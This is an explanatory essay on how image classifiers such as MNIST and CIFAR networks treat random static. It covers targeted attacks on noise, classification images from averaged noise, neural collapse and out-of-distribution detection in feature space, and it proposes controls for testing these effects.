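Static barely resembles any particular training example, so these weights hardly depend on which piece of static we attack. For standard Gaussian static and a typical MNIST digit, random overlap changes Φ by only about half a percent. The attack therefore adds nearly the same pattern to every piece of static with the same target, as we assumed in the two-group example. Attacks on deep networks are less uniform, as Fort's simultaneous attacks showed.

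Kumano and colleagues also considered training on the perturbations alone, without an underlying image or noise. They proved that the new network classifies inputs the same way as the original if the inputs meet certain conditions, including being far enough from the decision boundaries. The proof covers two classes and assumes that training barely changes the hidden layer's weights, which poorly describes most deep image classifiers.

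A perturbation need not contain features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Both kinds of attack can produce clear clusters in the attacked network, but only shared features give a reason to expect similar clusters in a separately trained network.

### The nearest plots of feature vectors

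None of these studies attacked static and then plotted the resulting feature vectors. *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (Shukla and Banerjee, 2023) includes a plot that comes fairly close, but it starts from real digits. Shukla and Banerjee trained one network to alter images of 4s so that another network would classify them as 9s. They then plotted feature vectors from the classifier's last hidden layer using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane. The original and altered 4s formed compact, separate clusters.

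This is weak evidence about how an ordinary classifier groups attacked inputs, because Shukla and Banerjee trained the classifier and the attacker together. Half of the classifier's training objective was to label real digits correctly, and the other half was to assign the altered digits to the target class. Training therefore directly pushed the classifier to separate original 4s from altered ones. An ordinary classifier is not trained on attacked images, and its weights stay fixed during the attack.

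In *Into the Void*, Zhang, Estro and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each MNIST digit to four numbers and then reconstructs it. They used a search algorithm to find empty places between the compressed digits, turned those points back into images with the autoencoder, and plotted the images. A separate classifier with 99.17% accuracy misclassified many of them.

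On a t-SNE plot, some of the misclassified images fell in the cluster of the digit they resembled. A 9 that the classifier labelled 7 appeared among the 9s, but a 7 that it labelled 5 appeared among the 5s. The plot used the autoencoder's four numbers, so its clusters don't show how the classifier organised the images. The search also had no target class, and many of the results were recognisable digits rather than rubbish. The experiment is still a useful warning that two networks can group the same image differently.

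### Controls for a sound test

A direct experiment would push noise inputs towards each class and compare their feature vectors with those of real pictures and unattacked noise. Controls would help separate real findings from effects of the attack or the plot.

One control is to repeat the attack on an untrained network with the same architecture. Successful attacks must create gaps between clusters in that network too, so gaps alone are not evidence that training created the clusters. If the trained network's clusters are no more compact than the untrained network's, training probably didn't create them. Both attacks should reach the same confidence, because a stronger attack usually widens the gaps.

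As a control, another network should learn the same pictures with shuffled labels. It has to memorise each picture's label, because the pictures in a class have no common content. If clustering is equally strong in this network, it can't depend on meaningful classes. This control is especially important because, in the artificial experiment with memorised noise, even random labels produced perturbations that a new network could learn from.

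The experimenter should also run the attacked inputs through a second trained network, without optimising them further, and measure whether the groups remain in its feature space. With ten classes and the same number of inputs for each target, the second network's predictions would match the targets 10% of the time by chance. For comparison, the experimenter should add a fixed random pattern to each group, with the same length as the perturbations. If random patterns produce the same groups, the attack's choice of direction didn't matter.

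With 200 points in a 512-dimensional feature space, some flat boundary will almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even if we assign the points to groups at random. An experimenter who fits a boundary should therefore test it on attacked inputs not used in the fit.

It is safer to measure distances in the full feature space than on a plot. One simple score is

(distance between groups − distance within a group) / distance between groups

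The score is near 0 when the groups overlap and near 1 when they are compact and far apart. In the example with two groups of static, it is 0.008 for raw pixels and 0.61 when the network keeps nine directions. If attacked static joins the real trucks, the score between the static and the trucks should be near 0.

Plots made with t-SNE or the similar method UMAP need extra care because both are designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close together on the plane, which distorts larger distances. Both also adjust to local density, so a tight group and a loose one can look equally compact, and the width of a gap may mean little. Zhang and colleagues recommend studying empty space in the original dimensions, because reducing the dimensions squeezes it out. If a plot is still useful as an illustration, it should include real pictures and unattacked noise, and the experimenter should repeat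 it with different settings and random seeds to see which groups remain.

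## What does averaging the noise in each class reveal?

A gradient attack uses a network's weights to find patterns that push noise into a chosen class. Someone who can see only the labels can look for such patterns by showing the classifier many images of plain noise, sorting them by label, and averaging each group pixel by pixel. The average for a class is its classification image. If noise that happens to be slightly brighter along the curves of a 3 is more likely to be labeled "3", those curves will appear in the average, even though nobody could see them in a single input.

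Ahumada and colleagues devised the method to study human hearing, but vision researchers have used it most, according to *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*. In most human experiments, the noise covers a real picture or sound, and researchers subtract the average noise for one answer from the average for the other. But Gosselin and Schyns (2003) used white noise alone in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*. Their observers firmly believed they saw a letter S in it, and the researchers reconstructed the remembered shape from the noise and the observers' answers.

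*A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* explains that experiments using only noise typically took each person thousands of trials. Adding the noise to a blurred face reduced that to several hundred. Such experiments are much easier with networks, and Borji and Lin could run a million small images through a large one in about two minutes.

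### Why the average recovers a linear template

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" whenever w · x is positive, and x is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in every pixel. We can split x into a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The answer depends only on the part along w. In Gaussian noise the two parts are independent, so sorting by answer has no effect on the perpendicular part, which still averages zero. The part along w is a normally distributed number, and the "yes" group contains only its positive half, which averages σ√(2/π). Therefore

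average of x when the answer is "yes" = 0.80 σ × w / (length of w)

The average points exactly along the weight vector, but it is very faint. Its length of 0.80σ, spread over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, amounts to a typical change of 0.03σ per pixel.

Averaging a limited number of images leaves some random noise. For n images, this noise has a length of about σ√(784/n), which is 0.89σ for 1,000 images and 0.28σ for 10,000. The average of 1,000 images therefore contains slightly more noise than template, and the cosine of the angle between this average and w is about 0.67. With 10,000 images, the cosine is about 0.94.

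These figures assume that the classifier outputs "yes" for half the inputs. If it outputs "yes" only when w · x exceeds some threshold, the length of the average depends on how many inputs exceed it. The table gives these lengths in units of σ for a million MNIST-sized noise inputs.

| Share of noise in the class | Images in the class | Length of the template | Length of the leftover noise |
|---|---|---|---|
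| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.37 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1.75 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 900,000 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The few noise images assigned to a rare class each match its template unusually well, so their average is a long vector. If the classifier assigns nearly all the noise to one class, that class's average barely differs from the average of all the noise.

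A related result holds for deep networks. Instead of sorting the inputs, we can weight each one by the probability p_k that the network gives to class k. For Gaussian noise with mean 0, a standard theorem known as Stein's lemma gives

average of x p_k(x) = σ² × average of ∇p_k(x)

The right-hand side contains the gradient that Goodfellow and colleagues followed in their one-step attack. The weighted average of the noise is therefore the direction of that attack, averaged over many starting points. The average shows the gradient clearly if it points the same way everywhere, but much of it cancels if its direction varies between pieces of noise.

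### One million noise images

Borji and Lin grouped the million white-noise images from their MNIST test by the label the convolutional network had given them, then averaged each group. The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. When they fed all ten averages back into the network, it labelled them all correctly except the average for 8, which it labelled a 2.

The failure for 8 is less surprising given that most of the noise was labelled 8. The ten class averages, each weighted by its class's share of the noise, must add up to the average of all the noise. So wherever the weighted average of the other nine classes is brighter than the overall average, the average for 8 must be slightly darker, and vice versa. The resulting image needn't look like an 8.

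To measure how much information the averages contain, Borji and Lin used them as templates to classify real test pictures. They multiplied each picture by each template, pixel by pixel, added up the products, and chose the class with the largest sum. They did the same with the average training picture of each class and, for MNIST, with the weights of a logistic regression classifier (the same model as softmax regression).

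| Templates | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise averages, convolutional network | 25.8% | 23.71% |
| Noise averages, logistic regression | 47.6% | not reported |
| Average training pictures | 63.1% | 28.69% |
| Logistic regression weights | 83.8% | not reported |

All of these beat the 10% expected from guessing. But the convolutional network's averages did far worse than those from logistic regression, even though only the network's look like digits. A template can be useful without looking like its class. To tell a 3 from an 8, for example, it should emphasise the left side, where the two digits differ, and can ignore the strokes they share.

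Logistic regression is linear, so its noise averages should be close to combinations of its weight vectors, yet they scored much lower than the weights. One likely reason is that the averages differ in length. If the model rarely assigns noise to a class, that class has a long average, which produces large sums and causes the class to be chosen too often. Scaling all the averages to the same length would make the comparison fairer.

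The CIFAR-10 averages didn't resemble animals or vehicles. Borji and Lin suggested that this is because objects in photographs are less consistently aligned than digits. The average training pictures are blurry for the same reason, and they scored only five points higher.

Adding the MNIST averages to an input can also change the network's prediction. When Borji and Lin mixed noise and a digit's average in equal parts, the network gave the intended label 20.7% of the time, compared with 10% for unmixed noise. When the average made up 80% of the mix, the rate was 66.6% for noise and 21.4% for real digits. This attack is weak compared with gradient-based attacks, but it requires only the network's labels.

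A more practical use is finding a backdoor, a pattern that someone has planted in the training data to control the output. Borji and Lin put a small x in the top-left corner of half the training zeros and relabelled those pictures as 1s. The trained network was almost perfect on clean digits but classified every zero marked with an x as a 1. Its classification images had a strong spot in that corner. They also found a planted shape in a CIFAR-10 network. The average gradient over the MNIST training pictures showed the planted region too, but less clearly.

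### Noise with faint structure

Borji and Lin found that the MNIST averages began to resemble digits after 10,000 noise images in total. To reduce the number further, they replaced white noise with random images that shared some structure with the training data. They described each training digit as a sum of 960 Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches of different sizes, positions and orientations. They then found the 250 main ways these descriptions varied from digit to digit, and made each noise image by combining random amounts of these variations.

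With a million such images, the averages looked more like their classes. Used as templates, they scored 35.5% on MNIST, up from 25.8%, and 41.21% on FashionMNIST. A similar procedure on CIFAR-10 scored 21.67%, slightly below the score with white noise. The images were also spread very unevenly across classes. On FashionMNIST, one class received 484,047 of the million images and another received only three, too few for their average to be much more than random noise.

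The better-looking averages are partly a product of the noise. If the pixels have covariance Σ, the average for a linear classifier becomes

0.80 × Σw / √(w · Σw)

so it points along Σw instead of w. *Structure from Noise* (2025) demonstrates the effect in a problem from structural biology, where researchers pick out particles from very noisy microscope images by matching them to templates. When the inputs were pure white noise, the average of those that best matched a template reproduced the template. When the noise was correlated, its correlations reshaped the result.

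In Borji and Lin's test, the noise covariance Σ came from the training digits, so every noise image and every average was a combination of patterns found in digits. Even a classifier with random weights would produce averages made from those patterns, so an untrained network is an essential control. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* corrects for the correlations by multiplying the noise by the inverse of Σ before averaging.

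The problem is worse for the images that Borji and Lin generated with two briefly trained autoencoders. About 100 of these were enough to produce recognisable averages, but the images already contained faint digits. If a classifier sorts blurry 3s into one group, their average will look like a 3 regardless of which features the classifier used.

For ImageNet, Borji and Lin used structured noise based on CIFAR-10 photographs. The best templates, from ResNet-152, correctly classified 0.18% of 50,000 test photographs, or 90, compared with about 50 expected from guessing. DenseNet-201 scored 0.118% and VGG-19 scored 0.074%. Several of the networks assigned no noise to most classes, so those classes had no average. Borji and Lin suggested that more samples or full-size noise might help.

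### Averages for single units

Neuroscientists use nearly the same method on single cells. They show an animal random patterns, record when a neuron fires, and average the patterns that came just before each spike. The result is the spike-triggered average. An artificial unit has a graded activation y instead of spikes, so each noise input x counts in proportion to it:

spike-triggered average = (y_1 x_1 + … + y_N x_N) / (y_1 + … + y_N)

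If a unit computes a weighted sum with weights w and no constant, then applies ReLU, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives an average of 1.25σ × w / (length of w). The method should therefore recover first-layer filters almost perfectly, especially since each of these units responds to only a small patch of the image.

Borji and Lin found that, with a million random patterns, the first-layer averages for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks matched the trained filters. This confirms that the method works, but anyone with the network can already read the first-layer weights directly. The method is more useful in deeper layers, where a unit's weights apply to other activations and have no direct meaning in pixels. The averages there showed structures such as oriented edges.

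Some ReLU units in the CIFAR-10 network produced no usable average. Borji and Lin replaced ReLU in the convolutional layers with tanh, an S-shaped function that also gives negative outputs. These results may therefore not carry over to an ordinary ReLU network.

They also averaged the activations inside the CIFAR-10 network over noise that it had labelled as automobiles. Adding the sixth convolutional layer's average to the activations for a picture of a frog made the network label the picture an automobile. The averages for some classes, such as cat and bird, changed labels more easily than those for others, such as horse.

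### What an average can't show

A classification image is a first-order description, meaning it treats each pixel's influence as fixed, regardless of the other pixels. It gives an unbiased estimate of a template only if the classifier is linear.

A hypothetical unit responds to a bright vertical line in any of the 28 columns of an MNIST image. Its output is the largest of 28 weighted sums, one per column. Noise that is bright in column 5 excites it, and so does noise that is bright in column 20. Over many such inputs, the spike-triggered average is an evenly lit square, so an experimenter would conclude that the unit measures overall brightness.

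Convolution and pooling are meant to produce this tolerance to position, so the better a network is at finding an object anywhere in the picture, the less its classification images may reveal. The planted x was an easy case because it was always in the same corner. If it had moved, its traces would have been spread across the image.

The average noise can even be zero for a unit that responds strongly to a pattern. A unit with output (w · x)², for example, responds equally to a pattern and to its negative, with light and dark swapped, so the two cancel in the average. The variance of the noise still reveals the pattern. If we weight each input by the unit's output, the variance along w is three times its normal value, while the variance in directions perpendicular to w is unchanged.

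Spike-triggered covariance finds such directions, but Borji and Lin left it for future work. In human vision, the review *Classification images* covers several second-order methods. *Noise, multisensory integration, and previous response in perceptual disambiguation*, for example, compares two groups of answers by the average brightness of the noise and by its contrast. Second-order methods require estimating many more numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and their covariance matrix has about 4.7 million different entries.

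### Do convolutional networks extract features as people do?

Borji and Lin inferred from the digit-like averages that convolutional networks perhaps extract features in the same way as the human visual system. They attributed the difference to convolution because the averages from logistic regression, the fully connected network and the recurrent network didn't look like digits.

Their evidence doesn't support much of this. They judged the resemblance by eye and collected no classification images from people looking at digits. When they used the same approach on CIFAR-10, the convolutional averages didn't resemble anything recognizable. The MNIST result also has a simpler explanation. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position and pools neighbouring responses, so nearby pixels tend to have similar effects and the averages come out smooth. Logistic regression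 and the fully connected network have separate weights for each pixel, including random weights left over from initialization in the blank margins, which would make their averages look ragged. The recurrent network reuses the same weights for every row, but its weights for neighbouring columns can differ freely. Training a fully connected network with a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring weights would test this explanation.

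*Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2021) compared people directly with a network, using a face halfway between the average man and the average woman with noise added. Sixteen people each classified 1,000 noisy faces as male or female, and VGG-Face, a convolutional network, classified 20,000. The classification images from the people and the network had a correlation of 0.73. The correlation was highest for coarse patterns, at 0.87, and fell to 0.11 for the finest ones.

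AlexNet, which is also convolutional, classified clean faces by gender with 89.3% accuracy, but its classification image had a correlation of −0.04 with the human one. VGG-Face had first been trained to recognise individual people, and AlexNet to recognise categories of objects. Song and colleagues also tested a network with the same architecture as VGG-Face but trained on objects, and its classification image was again largely unlike the human one. Convolution alone is therefore not enough to make a network's template resemble the human one, and previous training matters a great deal. The noise in this experiment was added to a face, so the result may not extend to pure static.

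Laflamme and Enns (2019), in *Superstitious Perception*, asked people to detect a target in pure white noise and gave a convolutional network the same task. When people took a passive approach, letting the image come to them, they tended to report the target when the noise contained some evidence of it. When they searched actively, their false reports no longer followed the evidence. The network behaved more like the passive group, so how closely a network resembles people depends on how the people approach the task.

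*Investigating the impact of Gaussian noise on face recognition performance* (Jeon, Parde and Tong, 2024) cites earlier work in which convolutional networks were also worse than humans at recognising objects covered by Gaussian noise.

### Networks that learn the class averages

There is a mathematical reason to expect a simple template for each class in one kind of network. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, trained fully connected networks on pictures with most pixels replaced by random values. They kept the labels correct and tested the networks on clean pictures. A person can hardly recognise the training pictures when 75% of the pixels are replaced, but networks trained on them still classified 80% to 90% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

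They proved that with heavy enough corruption, a very wide network gives class i a score that is, apart from random error and factors common to all classes,

x · (average of class i − average of all training pictures)

The averages are those of the clean pictures, which the network never saw. The proof uses a standard approximation for infinitely wide networks, in which a prediction is a weighted combination of the training labels. Each label's weight depends on how much the test picture overlaps with that training picture. If the training pictures were pure noise, they would be interchangeable, but a small surviving signal slightly raises the test picture's overlap with pictures of the right class. Adding these increases over a class gives the overlap with the class average, while the random parts mostly cancel.

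The same reasoning shows how much data the network needs. For a fraction p of replaced pixels, d pixels per picture and n training pictures per class, the squared signal divided by the variance of the error is proportional to

(1 − p)² × d × n

If the fraction of surviving pixels halves, the network needs four times as many examples to compensate. Average logits matched the formula almost exactly in networks with 2,048 units per layer, trained on 4,000 pictures with 97% of the pixels replaced by noise. The match became noticeably worse once less than about 90% of the pixels were noise. The theorem therefore can't explain the digit-like averages of Borji and Lin's network, which was trained on clean digits.

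This suggests an experiment: training several fully connected networks on heavily corrupted digits. The score is linear in that case, so white noise should recover its templates. Averaged over the networks, the classification images should look like blurred digits with the average digit subtracted. Borji and Lin trained a fully connected network on clean digits, and its averages didn't look like digits. If training the same architecture on corrupted digits produces digit-like averages, then such images require neither convolution nor anything resembling human vision.

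## Where does noise land inside the network?

A classification image relates the pixels of the noise to the final label and skips the layers in between. The activations of those layers can show at which layer the network's response to static begins to differ from its response to a photograph. They can also show whether static labelled "frog" has a feature vector close to those of real frogs or merely falls on the frog side of the decision boundary.

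### Four measurements

Suppose a layer has n units, and one input produces the activations a = (a_1, …, a_n) there. Most studies use some version of these measurements:

| Measurement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Activation size (norm) | √(a_1² + … + a_n²) |
| Share of units that fire | (number of activations above 0) / n |
| Number of directions spanned | (λ_1 + … + λ_n)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_n²) |
| Distance to class c | length of a − μ_c |

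Here μ_c is the average activation vector of the training pictures in class c. The number of directions is the participation ratio of the activations of many noise inputs, a measure Salvatore and colleagues used for class regions. Layers differ in size and scale, so experimenters need to compare each measurement with the same measurement for real test pictures.

The measurements can appear to contradict one another. For example, a layer might have 100 units that all have an activation of 0.5 on photographs. If 95 of them fall to 0.3 on static and the other five rise to 3, the average activation drops from 0.5 to 0.44, but the norm rises from 5 to 7.3. Depending on the measure, a researcher could truthfully report either weaker or stronger activations on static.

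### Why different pieces of static end up close together

At the first layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of a small patch of noise. If the noise has mean zero and the layer adds no constant, half of the sums are positive, so half of the units fire after ReLU. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each square of four neighbouring units, so a pooled unit stays at zero only if all four sums are negative. If the sums are independent, this happens 1 time in 16, and about 94% of pooled units fire. In a photograph, neighbouring sums usually have the same sign, so the share of pooled units that fire stays closer to half.

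Many networks end by averaging each channel over all positions. ResNet-50 averages 49 positions. If static affected each position independently, the average would vary between static images only a seventh as much as a single position does. The real reduction is smaller because the positions respond to overlapping parts of the image, but averaging should still make the feature vectors of static images more alike.

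A general theorem points the same way. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) applies it to networks. Suppose a unit's output f changes by at most τ for each unit of distance that the input moves. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the standard form of the theorem is

probability that f(x) is more than t from its average ≤ 2 exp(−t² / (2σ²τ²))

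Two CIFAR-sized images of standard Gaussian noise are typically 78 units apart. With τ = 0.5, their outputs could differ by as much as 39, but by the theorem, more than 99.9% of outputs lie within 2 of the average. The guarantee is weak when τ is large.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, averaged the feature vectors of uniform noise to get a point F*, then measured how far the feature vectors of other inputs were from it. In a LeNet trained on MNIST, digits moved away from F* during training, while FashionMNIST clothing stayed close. In a network trained on celebrity faces, pictures without faces tended to be nearest to F*, followed by poor-quality faces, then clear ones.

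Their explanation starts with the untrained network, where nearly all inputs have similar feature vectors. If training changes the weights in very small steps, the feature vector F(x) moves at the rate

dF(x)/dt = −[Θ(x, x_1) g_1 + … + Θ(x, x_M) g_M]

where g_m is the gradient of the training error with respect to the features of picture x_m. Θ(x, x_m) measures how similarly changes in the weights affect the features of x and x_m. Inputs that have little in common with the training pictures therefore move less and stay near the starting point.

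This is better evidence about unfamiliar pictures than about static, because Huang and colleagues assumed that uniform noise was the most unfamiliar input and built the landmark from it. But if static does gather near one point, that would help explain why networks put nearly all of it in a few classes. A network's confidence would depend on where that point lies. If it were well inside the "frog" region, the network would confidently label static "frog" every time.

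### Activation size and unusual patterns

Kang and colleagues attributed the weaker activations they saw on unfamiliar pictures to a poorer match with the next layer's weights. For activations φ, they measured this match as

(length of the part of φ within the main weight directions)² / (length of φ)²

The trends seen on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also appeared in a ResNet-50 tested on sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. Networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither behaved similarly, so the shrinkage doesn't depend on one kind of normalisation.

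*DAVIS* (2026) likewise reports that, in most feature dimensions, activations had a higher mean, standard deviation and maximum on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. But Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, dispute that unfamiliar inputs generally have shorter feature vectors. They say much of the earlier evidence came from simple networks trained for an unusually long time.

A few units can also respond much more strongly than usual. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) averaged each unit's activation in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The averages were nearly the same for all units on ImageNet photographs, but they varied widely on photographs of plants and animals outside ImageNet's classes, with some units averaging very high.

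Sun and colleagues tested whether these peaks mattered by capping every activation at 1.00, which is higher than 90% of activations on familiar photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.08% to 73.75%, but the outputs for unfamiliar photographs became much easier to tell apart from those for familiar ones. The peaks therefore probably caused much of the network's overconfidence.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the peaks came from the averages that batch normalisation stores during training. When they recalculated these averages from a batch of the unfamiliar photographs, the peaks disappeared. But networks with two other kinds of normalisation also had irregular activations, so batch normalisation can't be the only cause.

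The pattern may also depend on the architecture. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that ResNet-50's activations on unfamiliar photographs roughly followed a Laplace distribution, which produces very large values more often than a bell curve with the same spread. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, activations on both familiar and unfamiliar photographs looked like the positive half of a bell curve, though the spread differed between the two.

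There is less evidence on noise itself. Sun and colleagues fed standard Gaussian noise to their ResNet-50 and found the same uneven pattern with high peaks. Müller and Hein found that black and single-colour images often produced small activations and short feature vectors. These findings are compatible because noise varies from pixel to pixel and a black image doesn't, so a test on single-colour images can't replace a test on noise.

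### Neural collapse

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes a simple arrangement that feature vectors approach if training continues after the network has learned its training pictures. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards a single point, the class centre. Measured from the average of all the centres, μ_G, the K centres are equally long and as far apart in angle as they can be:

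cosine of the angle between μ_i − μ_G and μ_j − μ_G = −1/(K − 1)

For ten classes, the cosine between any two class centres is −1/9, an angle of about 96°. The weight vectors of the output layer line up with the same centres. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this arrangement in modern networks, because the arrangement minimises their training objective.

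Real networks may only approach neural collapse. In the two-layer ReLU networks studied in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025), the feature vectors of a class align in direction but can still differ in length.

Neural collapse describes only the features of training images, so it doesn't determine where other inputs land. Even in a fully collapsed network, the features of a noise image can move far along the many directions that don't affect the logits, without changing the image's label or confidence.

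For example, suppose the frog logit leads the other nine by 10 on a training frog, which gives 99.96% confidence. Suppose also that the feature vector of a piece of static is just as far from μ_G, but points 60° away from the frog centre, and that its component outside the frog direction is at right angles to every class. Its frog logit leads by 5, which still gives 94% confidence, but the static is as far from the frog centre as the frog centre is from μ_G. High confidence doesn't mean that the feature vector is near those of real frogs.

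*NECO* (2023) extended neural collapse to out-of-distribution data. It proposes that, as training continues, the average feature vector of such data, μ_OOD, becomes perpendicular to every class centre:

(μ_c · μ_OOD) / (length of μ_c × length of μ_OOD) → 0

Two trained networks followed this pattern, with the ratio staying close to zero. But this result is an average over a whole dataset. If half of the inputs leaned strongly towards the frog centre and the other half leaned equally strongly away from it, the average could still be perpendicular to it. Researchers should also report the angle for each input when they test static.

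It is unclear whether neural collapse makes unfamiliar inputs easier to recognise. *NECO* cites work by Haas and colleagues as evidence that it can help, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites them for the opposite view. Both effects are plausible, since compact classes leave more empty space around them, but a network that keeps only what separates its training classes may discard the information that would reveal an unfamiliar input.

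### How far is noise from the real classes?

Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, although the pictures in a class vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for this. For an input with feature vector h, its square is

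(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where Σ is the covariance of the feature vectors around their own class centres, pooled over all classes. A gap of 4 in a direction where classes have a standard deviation of 2 contributes (4/2)² = 4. A gap of only 1 where the standard deviation is 0.1 contributes 100.

Lee and colleagues measured how far each picture was from the nearest class in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. With the last hidden layer alone, house numbers were farther away than CIFAR-10 test pictures in 94% of random pairs. Combining all the layers raised this to 98%. In a DenseNet, early layers often separated other unfamiliar photographs better than the final features did.

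That seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues, who found the clearest differences in the last hidden layer. Huang and colleagues' results suggest why both findings can be right. In the early layers of a network trained on dogs, photographs of other ImageNet objects looked much like dogs, because the two sets share colours and textures. House numbers differed from CIFAR-10 photographs at every layer. Static has very different low-level statistics from photographs, so it should stand out in the early layers, even if a later layer moves it close to a class.

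Müller and Hein tested the Mahalanobis method on 17 kinds of noise and simple synthetic images. They set the cut-off so that 95% of real test pictures passed, and counted a failure whenever at least 10% of the artificial images passed too.

| Network | Failures with original feature vectors | Failures after scaling each vector to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 | 5 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| SwinV2 | 10 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
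| ViT-CLIP | 14 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

Many of these images appeared to belong to a real class only because their feature vectors were short. In SwinV2, shorter vectors had smaller Mahalanobis distances whether or not the picture was familiar. Müller and Hein found that the method detected unfamiliar photographs more easily when they lengthened the vectors, and detected fewer when they shortened them. Scaling all vectors to the same length removed this effect, but it also made the covariance estimate fit the classes better. Still, a claim that noise lands inside a class should hold for the vector's direction as well as its distance from the class.

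### When unfamiliar inputs land on top of a class

Networks do sometimes map unfamiliar inputs to the same region of feature space as familiar ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse. The term is easily confused with neural collapse, in which the features of training images from the same class converge, but a network can have either without the other.

A ReLU network that turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features inevitably loses some information. Within each linear region, at least 2,560 independent directions in pixel space leave the feature vector unchanged. No method that uses only the feature vector can distinguish two inputs that differ solely in those directions.

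One remedy is to require that distances between inputs survive, at least roughly, in feature space:

L_1 × d(x, x′) ≤ distance between h(x) and h(x′) ≤ L_2 × d(x, x′)

where d is a suitable measure of distance between inputs. The lower limit stops different inputs from sharing a feature vector, and the upper limit stops small changes from having huge effects. A network that compresses pixels can't satisfy the lower limit for every pair if d is ordinary pixel distance.

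*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tested remedies for feature collapse on ResNet-18 networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Constraints of this kind reduced the collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Some features still collapsed completely when the network was trained to reconstruct its input.

Optimised noise can also land on a class. Lee and colleagues created "garbage images" by adjusting pixels to minimise the Mahalanobis distance to a CIFAR-10 class centre. The images looked like random noise, and the classifier gave them the intended label. This doesn't show that unoptimised noise lands there, because these images were optimised to approach the class centre.

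### Does an attack change every layer?

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, examined how a targeted attack on a real image affects each layer. They took a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to CIFAR-10, kept its weights fixed, and trained a linear probe (a single layer that predicts the class from activations) on every layer. They then attacked 128 images so that the full classifier misclassified them, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

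The probability of the target class rose only in the very last layers. If the attack made the classifier label a dog as a car, probes on the middle layers still mostly predicted "dog".

Middle layers are still vulnerable to direct attack. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the probe on a particular layer, its accuracy fell to zero. The damage was mostly limited to nearby layers, so attacks on early layers had little effect on middle or late ones, and vice versa. The middle layers had resisted the first attack because it did not target them.

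A layer's activations can also change without moving towards the target class. In Kang and colleagues' test on altered MNIST digits, for example, activations grew at every layer they measured. Activation size and probe predictions therefore measure different things, and an experiment on static should record both.

No one seems to have published a version of the probe experiment that starts from static. Lee and colleagues' garbage images come closest. In one test, they optimised the images only at the last hidden layer, and in another at the end of every residual block. In both tests, their method, which combines distances from several layers, separated the garbage from real test pictures better than the other detectors did.

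The combined score doesn't show whether the detector recognised the garbage images from the middle layers or from their unusual closeness to a class centre. If the feature vectors of a class form a 512-dimensional bell curve, their squared Mahalanobis distance to its centre averages 512. A garbage image with a distance near zero would therefore be unusually close, and a detector that learns from examples could use that.

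*A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used 10,000 images each of Gaussian noise, uniform noise and evolved fooling images with at least 99.9% confidence. These inputs are suitable for comparing fooling images directly with plain noise, but the experiment scored detectors, and a detection score alone doesn't show where in the network the two start to differ.

Probes would need careful interpretation on static. A probe with a softmax output has to name a class, just like the full classifier, and static has no original class for the middle layers to preserve. The useful comparison is between the same piece of static before and after the attack. An experimenter could plot the target's probability at each layer, along with

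length of the change in activations / typical distance between two pieces of static at that layer

I expect both the ratio and the probability to stay low until late in the network, because attacks on static are usually faint compared with the noise. If the ratio rose early but the probability did not, the attack would be changing early activations in ways that only later layers turn into evidence for the target.

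### Near the frog cluster is not the same as frog-like

If static has a feature vector close to those of real frog images in both distance and direction, the output layer will score it much as it scores a frog. The earlier layers may still have processed the static differently, because each feature combines many earlier activations and different combinations can produce the same value.

*Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) uses this freedom in one of its algorithms, which starts with a chosen output and works backwards through the network one layer at a time. At each linear layer, the algorithm adds random changes that don't affect that layer's output. The resulting images look random but receive nearly perfect scores for the chosen class. An image with no visible frog parts can therefore produce a frog-like feature vector.

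Unusual activations don't establish that an image is meaningless, either. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) found that hidden units in two networks responded differently to real photographs and to pictures from two AI image generators. The difference might come from fine texture that doesn't affect whether a person can recognise the subject.

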